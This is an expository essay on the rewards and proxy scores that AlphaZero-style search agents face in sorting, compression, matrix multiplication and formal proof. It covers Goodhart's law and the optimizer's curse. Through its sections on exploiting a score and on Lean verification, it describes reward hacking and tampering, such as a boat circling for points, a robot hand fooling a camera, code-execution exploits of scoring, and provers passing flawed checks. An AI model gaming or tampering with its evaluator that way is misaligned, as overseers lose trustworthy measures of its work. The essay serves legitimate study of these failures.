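# Rewards, proxy metrics and simulator exploitation when game-playing search agents are applied to real problems

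## What a game supplies and a real problem does not

AlphaZero and MuZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level by playing against themselves. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published AlphaZero in 2017 and MuZero in 2019. Both are search agents, programs that choose actions by looking ahead through many possible sequences, usually with neural networks to guide them. DeepMind has since applied programs derived from them to problems outside games, including sorting code, video compression and matrix multiplication. A chess game ends with an undisputed result, but a compressed video or a sorting routine has no winner, so engineers have to write their own score. The agent will optimize that score even where it is flawed.

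### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero has one neural network with two outputs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write it as (p, v) = f(s). The network takes a board position s and returns the policy p, which gives a probability for each possible move, and the value estimate v, a number that predicts how the game will end. Training starts from random settings, so neither output is useful at first.

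Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses the network's outputs to choose moves. It is a look-ahead method that grows a tree of possible moves from the current position and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. The search runs many short simulations, each of which starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds it to the tree and includes its value in the running average of every move along the path.

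At each step down the tree, the search takes the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus that favours moves the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for MuZero, whose search closely follows AlphaZero's. The bonus is roughly 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n), where P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to that move, and N is the number of visits to all moves from the same position. Suppose N is 100 and the network gives a move a probability of 0.1. If the search has never tried the move, its bonus is 1.25, which is large given that values run from 0 to 1. If nine of the hundred visits went to the move, its bonus is only 0.125, and the search will return to it only if its results are good.

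AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move in training and then picked a move in proportion to the visits each had received. It played both sides. At the end of a game the program applied the rules to the final position and recorded the outcome z as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then adjusted the network to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the value estimate missed the result. The middle term pulls the policy towards π, the move probabilities that the search derived from its visit counts. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The network therefore learns to predict immediately what the search took 800 simulations to work out, and the next search starts from better predictions.

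AlphaZero's chess training took 44 million games and nine hours on several thousand of Google's own chips. It overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours, and later lost none of a hundred games against it. The same algorithm, with almost no retuning, did as well in shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical reward), credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

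In this loop, the policy and the value v are estimates, and the search averages estimates. Only the rules of the game are exact. They determine which positions can follow from which and who won. Training over millions of games corrects errors in v because the game result z is always right.

### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero uses the rules during the search as well as at the end of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues list three uses within the search tree: working out the position that follows a move, listing the legal moves, and recognising that a game is over. Few real problems come with rules that provide this information. MuZero replaces them with a learned model, a neural network trained to predict what follows from an action.

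The model has three functions. The first turns the observations so far (a board, or the recent frames of a video game) into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network does from a board. MCTS then searches over hidden states instead of board positions. The model is trained only to match its predicted policies, values and rewards to what the search and the game later produced, so a hidden state need not look like a board or hold enough information to reconstruct one.

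MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a new record on 57 Atari video games, where there is often no opponent and points arrive throughout play. The common description of MuZero as learning "without the rules" applies only to its look-ahead. The real game still supplies the legal moves in the current position and the result. MuZero can mispredict the consequences of a move, which AlphaZero cannot, but in a board game it still learns from the true result.

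### Four properties of a win

That verdict has four properties that are easy to overlook because chess players never have to think about them.

A game's reward is exact, since two people who know the rules will always agree on whether a position is checkmate. It takes little computation; AlphaZero could not otherwise have played 44 million games in nine hours. It is also complete, because nothing but the result matters. A Go player who wins by half a point has won as fully as one who wins by fifty, however ugly the play. The player also cannot alter the reward. AlphaZero can choose only legal moves, because the program sets the probability of every illegal one to zero, and no legal move can change the rules or how the game is scored.

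Silver and colleagues at DeepMind stopped chess and shogi games that ran past a maximum length and scored them as draws. This saved computing time but occasionally produced a result that the rules would not have given.

Many games lack one or more of the four. In NetHack, a dungeon-exploring game from 1987, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing. Researchers therefore train agents on the game's running score, which also rises when the player kills monsters or collects gold. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. These agents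 were not AlphaZero-style searchers, and the problem was that the score was an incomplete measure of success. Self-play largely removes the need for such a substitute in two-player board games, because every game gives both sides a result however badly they play.

Code that sorts short lists of numbers runs trillions of times a day. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned the search for better sorting code into a single-player game. Their agent, AlphaDev, adds one processor instruction at a time and wins by producing a program that is both correct and fast. The program should be correct on every possible list, but a test can only check the lists it includes. Speed is even harder to score, because a program's running time varies between runs and between machines, and measuring it properly takes far longer than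 detecting a checkmate. The people who maintain a software library may also want code they can read, as well as code that runs fast.

The fourth property is harder to judge. The routine and the code that tests and times it are both programs. AlphaDev can only append instructions from a restricted set, so it is fairly close to a chess player choosing among legal moves. An agent that could write any program and run it on the machine that does the scoring might be able to interfere with the tests or the timing.

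Completeness may be the hardest property for designers to restore, because they often do not know what they have left out. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an evaluator scores the results. It has no AlphaZero-style tree search, but its users must also write down what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer the system towards valid solutions.

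Besides the win, games also supply a fixed starting point. Every game of chess starts from the same position, whereas an agent that compresses videos has to handle varied ones, including some it has never seen. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) mentions this difficulty alongside the many measures of quality that matter to viewers.

### The substitutes

Engineers have used several kinds of signal in place of a game's win. The table lists them roughly in order of how many of the four properties they keep, from most to fewest. The evaluator is the code and equipment that turn the agent's output into a score.

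| Signal | What the score rests on | Representative system |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | A calculation or proof checker that settles whether the result is right | AlphaTensor (matrix multiplication), AlphaProof (formal proof) |
| Tests | The program's output on chosen inputs, compared with the expected output | AlphaDev (sorting) |
| Measured time | How long the result takes to run on real hardware | AlphaDev again |
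| Constraint | A limit that the solution must respect while something else improves | MuZero-RC (video compression) |
| Proxy metric | A cheap quantity, such as estimated wire length, optimized in place of the one that matters | AlphaChip (chip layout) |
| Simulator or learned model | A hand-written program, or a trained network, that imitates the real system | MuZero |

Exact checks and tests both give what researchers call a verifiable reward, meaning that a procedure inspects the result itself, without judgement from a human or a learned model. A reward can be verifiable even if the procedure is not thorough. A proof checker examines every step of a proof, whereas a test suite examines only the cases that someone thought of.

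Real systems combine these signals. MuZero-RC looks ahead with a learned model of the video encoder, but its reward comes from the video that the actual encoder produced. AlphaDev needs both tests of correctness and a measure of speed, because a fast program is useless if it doesn't sort.

Four of the systems in the table descend from the game players. AlphaTensor, from *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), is built on AlphaZero. It loses one point per move, and if it reaches the end of its game, the resulting method is guaranteed to multiply correctly. AlphaDev's main learning algorithm also extends AlphaZero. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as AlphaZero-inspired. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a language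 in which a computer verifies every step. MuZero-RC, from *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022), is based on MuZero and picks a compression setting from 0 to 255 for each frame. It wins or loses by comparison with its own past results on the same video, a scheme called self-competition.

AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve are outside the family. AlphaChip, a Google system, learns by reinforcement to place the blocks of a computer chip, without AlphaZero's tree search. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, has a language model "mutate" the better ones, and scores the new programs with an evaluator that, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides. Both are useful comparisons because a bad score can mislead any strong optimizer, but they provide only indirect evidence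 about tree search.

### Exploiting a score

An agent exploits a score when it raises the score without serving the purpose behind it. Researchers also call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues proposed a stricter, mathematical definition, which *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy reward is "unhackable" with respect to the true reward if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. A win in chess meets this condition trivially because it is itself the true reward. Most proxies will not meet it, so the practical question is how far an agent can raise the proxy return before the true return stops rising with it.

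An agent can exploit a score without breaking any rules. Dharna and colleagues retell the best-known case, a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. The researchers rewarded an agent (again, not a tree searcher) with the game's points, assuming that points reflected progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, but on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players. Every move was legal and the scoring code worked as written, but the score was too high for what the agent had achieved.

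Altering the evaluator is a different problem, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls reward tampering. The paper uses the term for interference with either the reward function or the information that reaches it, and deliberately excludes cases like the lagoon. One of its examples is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent that found the sequence could in principle give itself any score. Redesigning the points would fix the problem in CoastRunners but not this one, which requires the designer to keep the agent's actions away from the scoring code.

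It is sometimes unclear whether an agent has produced a legal output that the score overrates or has interfered with the scoring. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, people watched a simulated robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. It made no forbidden movement, but it spoiled the information the judges relied on. An agent that exploits a simulator glitch is easier to classify. If it leaves the simulator's code unchanged, it has produced a legal output that the score overrates.

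The evidence for these examples also differs. Researchers observed exploitation when the boat circled the lagoon. The Super Mario bug is real, but the agent that uses it to rewrite its own score is hypothetical, and Everitt and colleagues label the example "partially real". In chip layout, a proxy metric may track the real goal poorly. Measurements can establish this without showing that an agent exploited the gap, since a poor proxy can also mislead an agent that has found no exploit.

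## Why stronger search finds the errors in a score

A search compares many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. That score is usually high partly because the candidate is good and partly because the evaluator has overestimated it. A proxy can therefore mislead an agent even when the agent has found no exploit, and a larger search has more chances to find a large error.

### The best of n candidates

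Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error. Assume the true value and the error are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero, with variances a and b respectively. The search draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

The sum of two independent normal quantities is also normal, so the scores have variance a + b. The winner's score is therefore, on average, m × √(a + b), where m is the average maximum of n draws from a bell curve with variance 1. It is 3.24 for a thousand draws and 4.86 for a million. A standard result for normal variables divides a score s between its two parts:

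average true value = s × a / (a + b)

average error = s × b / (a + b)

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same division in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They interpret it as a split of the optimizer's effort between raising the true value and selecting noise, in proportion to the variances of value and noise. When both variances are 1, half of the winner's score is true value and half is noise.

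| Candidates | Winner's score | True value | Error | True value if the score had no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

A larger search finds better candidates, but their scores also overstate their true value by more. When the score is noisier, error makes up much more of the top score. If the error had nine times the variance of the true value, the top score among a thousand candidates would be about 10.3, of which only 1.0 would be true value.

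### The optimizer's curse

The overstatement appears even when the evaluator has no bias, meaning that its estimate for each option is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should still expect to be disappointed. The effect requires only errors in the estimates and a choice that depends on them, not normal distributions or a very large number of options.

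Even with only three options, all worth exactly zero, the highest estimate averages 0.85 if the errors have a standard deviation of 1. This overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart, replacing the original paper's figures of 0.22 and 0.05, which came from a simulation mistake. The overestimate is therefore largest among candidates of nearly equal value, which a search is likely to be comparing late in an optimization.

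Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average. In the equal-variance example, this halves every score. That corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking, so the search returns the same candidate. Shrinking changes the choice only if the evaluator measures some candidates less reliably than others. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the related point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the naive estimate of what a decision will deliver is too high even if the decision is good.

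### Heavy-tailed errors

More search always helps in the normal model because very large errors are so rare. About one draw in 3.5 million lies more than five standard deviations above the average. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose instead that the probability of an error larger than x is 1/x³ (for x above 1), so that one candidate in a thousand has an error above 10 and one in a million has an error above 100. True values still follow the bell curve with variance 1. Among ten candidates, the largest error is typically around 2, and a candidate can still win because its true value is high. Among a million, the best true value is about 4.9 and the largest error is around 100, so the candidate with that error usually wins. Since errors are unrelated to true values, the winner is on average hardly better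 than a candidate picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove when this happens. They model optimization as accepting only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, and then raise the threshold without limit. The average true value of the accepted candidates returns to that of all candidates under these conditions:

- The error and the true value are independent, and the true value has a finite average.
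- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Roughly, when two such errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost certainly responsible for it.
- Large true values are rarer than large errors by more than a linear factor. For some p above 1, the ratio tᵖ × P(value > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows.

The paper calls the result catastrophic because so much selection yields no gain in true value. However, when the errors are independent, selecting on the score cannot push the average true value below that of a random candidate. The paper also proves a converse: if the errors are independent and their tail is thinner than any exponential, and the true value has no upper limit, stronger selection raises the average true value without limit.

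### Correlation among the best candidates

A proxy can correlate well with the real goal over a sample of candidates but much less well among the candidates a search would keep. Engineers often cite the first correlation to defend a proxy. In the equal-variance example, the correlation is 0.71 over all candidates, 0.30 among the top 1 percent by score and 0.25 among the top 0.1 percent. The top candidates have nearly the same score, so the score can explain little of the difference between their true values, which still vary considerably.

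El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal errors, the correlation between the score and the true value among the selected candidates goes to zero as selection gets stronger, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because the true value of those candidates keeps rising even as the score gets worse at ranking them. They find the same when the error and the true value are correlated, as long as the two are jointly normal and the true value has the larger variance.

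If the errors follow a power law, as in the 1/x³ example, and the true value has an upper limit, the proxy and the true value can become negatively correlated among the top candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 may then become counterproductive once the search keeps fewer than the top 14 percent. Keeping the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Under their rule of thumb for normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 would be enough to select one candidate in about fifty billion. A designer therefore learns little from the overall correlation without also knowing how the largest errors behave. A correlation measured on ordinary chip layouts also may not hold for optimized ones.

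One of their simulations shows that the highest-scoring option can be very poor even when score and true value are strongly correlated. They generated 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored each using a user model with one wrong parameter (how readily the user becomes addicted). The correlation between score and true value was 0.8, but the version with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986. The best version had a true value of 56,539.

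### Goodhart's law and dependent errors

These results are mathematical versions of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants. The regressional variant is selection on noise, as in the calculations above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal variant as optimization beyond the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In the adversarial variant, an agent manipulates the proxy.

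The last three usually break the assumption that errors are independent of true value, and without it even thin tails offer little protection. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The score is right on average at every true value. Yet a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a mediocre candidate, because an error near 10 is only five standard deviations from the mean, while a true value of 10 is ten standard deviations away. As the score needed to win rises, the average true value of the winners goes to zero.

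When a score's error depends on the true value, choosing the highest-scoring candidate can also be worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse candidates have heavier-tailed errors, and maximizing the score lowers the true value without limit.

### Repeated selection in tree search

Best-of-n sampling selects once, whereas Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) selects at every node and visits overrated positions more often. Those extra visits evaluate the positions beneath an overrated one, and averaging in their values dilutes an isolated error. Averaging does not help in this way when the network overrates a whole family of related positions.

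Training repeats this selection, because each search starts by favouring the moves the previous search favoured. In chess, the true result corrects a mistaken value estimate, but if the final score is itself wrong, training fits the value estimate to the wrong score, and nothing in the training loop corrects the error.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyzes how such mistakes accumulate in a simpler search. A language model solves a mathematics problem in steps, a second, learned model scores the partial solutions, and the search keeps only the top one. Joo and Klabjan assume that the score is the true value plus a bounded bias and normally distributed noise. Dead ends often outnumber partial solutions that can still succeed, and noise can give any dead end a high score. Generating more candidates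 therefore makes it more likely that at least one can succeed, but also that a dead end scores highly by chance. The search can't undo a wrong choice, so if the chance of one is at least 5 percent at every step, a twenty-step solution fails at least 64 percent of the time.

Keeping several partial solutions at each step reduces the danger, because the search then fails only if several dead ends outrank every viable candidate. MCTS can return to a neglected branch, so the 64 percent figure does not apply to it. Joo and Klabjan expect MCTS to help where it makes the scores more accurate, but they argue that repeated selection will still amplify any remaining errors.

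### Measurements of search strength and true quality

Gao and colleagues provided the classic measurement. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in bulk, so they treated a large reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then had a language model write up to 60,000 answers to a prompt and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. As n grew, the true score rose and then fell. It followed the curve

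true score = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

and α and β depend on the small reward model. The peak comes at d = α/2β. Going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2, so even a sixtyfold larger search adds only moderate pressure. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline.

Independent normal errors cannot make quality decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that scores on text written by a language model looked approximately normal. They suspect that dependence between error and quality caused the decline.

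*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible outcomes for the true reward: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) recommends a number of candidates that is "large but not too large", but notes that in practice it may be impossible to know how many is too many.

Evidence on tree search itself is more recent. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compared several methods, including MCTS, with generating complete solutions and picking the one with the highest score. Tree search used more computation and did no better. The learned scores were less reliable the further a partial solution was from its end. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar problem. Its search chose best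 when it completed each partial solution and scored the result, ignoring the scores of the partial solutions. Both papers show that a poor proxy wastes search effort, which is weaker evidence than showing that the true score falls as search grows.

The true reward did fall in one training experiment that used no tree search. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a language model to give a decision and the reasons for it, using deliberately weakened checkers, while an exact checker recorded the true reward. After 150 steps with one weakened checker, the proxy reward was 0.940 and the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The drop is modest, but the same amount of training on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871.

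Some methods reduce the damage. Joo and Klabjan's search keeps candidates that score well and differ from one another, because similar candidates tend to share errors. It improved on ordinary score-guided search by 17 to 35 percent on average. Combining several reward models also helps, but according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) it does not eliminate the problem.

### Candidates that are not independent, and errors that are small

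The best-of-n calculation treats candidates as independent draws, but a search agent concentrates on variations of whatever has scored well. If the scores of those variations share an error, the agent can increase it step by step and reach a candidate that random sampling would almost never produce. The number of candidates then understates how strongly the search has optimized the score.

If engineers measure the winner again, they mostly remove the effect of random noise, such as variation in a measured running time, because the new errors are no more likely to favour the winner than any other candidate. Measuring again does not remove a systematic error, because the same error recurs each time.

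If no score is wrong by more than c, the candidate the search picks is at most 2c worse than the best one it tried, however many it tries. The winner's true value is at most c below its score, its score is at least as high as the best candidate's, and the best candidate's score is at most c below its true value. This bound is useful only if c is small compared with the differences that matter. A pass-or-fail test has bounded errors, for example, but a wrong program that passes has an error as large as the whole scale. If the scores have no error, the highest-scoring candidate is always the best one tried, and trying more cannot make the result worse.

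## Exact checks in matrix multiplication and formal proof

AlphaTensor's score is almost free of error. It searches for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) using as few multiplications as possible. The usual method needs eight multiplications for two 2-by-2 matrices, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The saving grows with larger matrices because each entry can itself be a block of numbers, so a program can use the same scheme to multiply the blocks and save another eighth each time.

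### AlphaTensor's game

The first matrix has entries a₁ and a₂ in the top row and a₃ and a₄ in the bottom row. The entries of the second matrix, b, and the product, c, are numbered the same way. The first entry of the product is c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, and the other three are also sums of two terms. A 4 × 4 × 4 tensor, which is a cube of numbers, records all eight terms. Cell (i, j, k) holds 1 if aᵢbⱼ is one of the terms of cₖ, and 0 otherwise.

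This cube is the starting position. For each move, the player writes down three lists of four numbers, u, v and w, and the game subtracts the cube of products uᵢvⱼwₖ from the current cube. Each subtracted cube (a rank-one tensor) stands for one multiplication, in which the algorithm multiplies the u-weighted sum of the a's by the v-weighted sum of the b's and adds the result to the c's with weights w. The player finishes when only zeros remain. The subtracted cubes then add up to the starting cube, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications.

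Strassen's method is a game of seven moves:

| Move | Multiplication | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) | added to c₁ and c₄ |
| 2 | (a₃ + a₄) b₁ | added to c₃, subtracted from c₄ |
| 3 | a₁(b₂ − b₄) | added to c₂ and c₄ |
| 4 | a₄(b₃ − b₁) | added to c₁ and c₃ |
| 5 | (a₁ + a₂) b₄ | added to c₂, subtracted from c₁ |
| 6 | (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂) | added to c₄ |
| 7 | (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄) | added to c₁ |

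Entry c₂, for instance, is the sum of the products from moves 3 and 5, which is a₁b₂ − a₁b₄ + a₁b₄ + a₂b₄. The a₁b₄ terms cancel and leave the correct entry, a₁b₂ + a₂b₄. A cube of zeros means that the terms cancel correctly in all 64 cells. The cells hold the coefficients of a formula, and two formulas with the same coefficients agree for every pair of matrices. A finished game is therefore a proof that the method works, and nobody has to test it on sample matrices.

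The game also shows why look-ahead helps. Starting with move 3 clears one cell but puts non-zero numbers into three cells that held zeros. The position then looks worse, and the move helps only when later moves cancel those numbers.

Fawzi and colleagues gave AlphaTensor a reward of −1 per move, so for 2×2 matrices the usual method scores −8 and Strassen's scores −7. If the agent reaches the move limit before finishing, they also subtract an upper bound on the number of moves still needed. They compute this bound by cutting the leftover cube into flat slices and adding up the slices' matrix ranks, which gives the number of moves that one particular way of finishing would take. If a game stops after 12 moves and the bound is 3, the score is −15, and a correct method with 15 multiplications does exist. The agent therefore gains nothing by leaving a game unfinished, because an unfinished game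 can never score better than the best finished one.

Fawzi and colleagues limited AlphaTensor to coefficients from a small set, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2, partly to avoid rounding errors. They acknowledge that it may therefore miss efficient methods that need other coefficients. To widen the search, they also let it play in about 100,000 randomly chosen coordinate systems. Any solution found in one of these systems can be converted back exactly.

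The exact check also allowed AlphaTensor to use a more optimistic search than AlphaZero's. AlphaZero evaluates a position by the average result it expects, whereas AlphaTensor uses an optimistic estimate because only its best game matters. If the final score were noisy, this would make the optimizer's curse worse. In AlphaTensor's game, a mistaken estimate wastes search time but cannot make a wrong method reach a cube of zeros.

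### What the multiplication count leaves out

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is applied twice. The new method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In that version of the game, the program reduces every cell modulo 2 after each move, so a leftover 2 counts as zero. In ordinary arithmetic, the same 2 would be a wrong coefficient, and the method would give wrong answers. A method that works in ordinary arithmetic also works modulo 2 if its coefficients are whole numbers.

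AlphaTensor improved some records in ordinary arithmetic. For example, it multiplies a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 one with 76 multiplications, where the previous best was 80. For 4-by-4 matrices, it matched the existing record of 49 and found more than 14,000 different ways to reach it. All of them receive the same reward, −49, although they differ in other ways, such as how many of their coefficients are zero, which affects the number of additions.

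The reward also doesn't measure numerical stability, which is how much rounding errors grow during a calculation. If a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0, b₂ = 1 and b₄ = 100,000,000, a computer that keeps seven significant digits gets the correct answer with the usual method, c₂ = 1 × 1 + 0 × 100,000,000 = 1. With Strassen's method, it first computes b₂ − b₄ = −99,999,999, rounds this to −100,000,000, then adds a₁b₄ and gets 0. The proof is still valid because it applies to exact numbers. Fawzi and colleagues name stability and energy use as goals that a future reward could include, and in one experiment they added measured running time to the reward.

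Later systems have improved on these records. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced, in its white paper on AlphaEvolve, a method for multiplying 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve does not use AlphaZero-style tree search. Its result was new despite the larger number because the 47-multiplication method does not apply to complex matrices.

Other researchers study how the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows when n is very large. It grows roughly as a power of n, and the smallest possible power is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Strassen's method shows that the exponent is at most 2.81. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best upper bound known at the time from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Their search also had an exact target,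 because an earlier theorem shows that any solution satisfying a certain list of constraints gives a valid bound, however it was found. They could not calculate one quantity directly, so they used an upper limit for it, which can weaken the bound but cannot make it false.

### AlphaProof's reward

In Lean, a user states a theorem and proves it with tactics, which are short commands that each transform what remains to be proved. The tactics build a complete record of the argument, and a core program called the kernel checks that record step by step.

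Hubert and colleagues made formal proof into a game for AlphaProof. A position consists of the current assumptions and the remaining goals, and a move is a tactic. The agent loses one point for each tactic, and the game ends when Lean verifies a proof or the computing budget runs out. If a tactic splits a goal into several, the score counts only the longest branch. Two five-step goals therefore score better than a one-step goal and a nine-step goal, which encourages the agent to divide problems evenly. As in AlphaTensor's game, the points measure only length, and an exact check decides whether the agent has finished.

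AlphaProof checks proofs less strictly during the search than at the end. Lean has a placeholder called `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it so that people can fill the gap later. AlphaProof rejects every tactic that uses `sorry`, but its own software needs a similar device. When a goal splits, the software temporarily fills all but one of the parts with a private placeholder so that the agent can work on one part at a time. Because that placeholder could "prove" anything, every finished proof goes through the standard Lean program again, and a further command confirms that it relies only on Lean's three usual axioms, which mathematicians working in Lean accept without proof.

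With this reward, more search led to more solved problems. When Hubert and colleagues raised the search budget from two minutes to twelve hours per problem on one of Google's AI chips, AlphaProof's share of solved problems rose from 33.2 to 43.7 percent on past questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and from 27.9 to 39.4 percent on a set from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. Searches guided by learned scores have often failed to improve with more search. AlphaProof's value estimates are also learned and sometimes wrong, but the final check still rejects any false proof.

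### Formal statements that miss the intended problem

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement correctly translates the original problem.

AlphaProof's training was designed to tolerate bad translations. A language model translated about one million problems into some 80 million formal statements. In a test on 50 representative IMO problems, the model's first translation was right 60 percent of the time, and only 33 percent of the time in combinatorics. The errors did little harm in training because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement as written. A mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical question, and AlphaProof could learn as much from a correct disproof as from a correct proof.

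Translation errors matter once people treat the formal proof as an answer to the original problem. For the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. They could not translate one combinatorics problem on the first day, despite repeated attempts. AlphaProof solved three of the five. Two mathematicians acting as judges gave each solution full marks after a review that covered the translation, which the kernel could not check.

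Benchmarks rarely get such careful reading. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of these the software could prove the defect was real, for example by finding numbers that make the supposed theorem false. These figures are not an error rate, because many of the variants repeat the same problems.

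Some defects come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A statement can therefore look right to a mathematician but mean something else in Lean. Other defects come from missing conditions. One linear algebra exercise omitted the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, which the result needs.

The most misleading defect is a contradiction among the assumptions, because anything follows from a contradiction. One problem in CombiBench, a combinatorics collection, concerned the smallest period N of a sequence. The translator wrote that no number below N is a period, but zero is below N and, under the formal definition, is a period of every sequence. No sequence could satisfy the assumption, so a prover could derive a contradiction and prove the formal statement without doing any combinatorics.

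Errors of this kind raise a prover's score, while false statements lower it because no prover can prove them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found effects in both directions when they compared scores on corrected problems. Hubert and colleagues corrected miniF2F, a collection of school competition problems, before testing AlphaProof on it.

Software can detect some of these errors by searching for counterexamples or trying to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. Hubert and colleagues also had a small version of AlphaProof try to prove that a machine translation was equivalent to an expert's. This works only when an expert has already written a correct version. Otherwise, a person has to compare the formal statement with the problem.

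### Faults in the software around the kernel

Even with a correct statement, a false proof can earn the reward if the software that runs Lean misreports the result. This happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that DeepSeek released in April 2025. It was trained by reinforcement learning to write whole proofs, without AlphaZero-style tree search. In Jiang's forum discussion *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), mathematicians and programmers noticed within a day that two proofs printed in DeepSeek's paper proved almost nothing. Both relied on a tactic called `apply?`.

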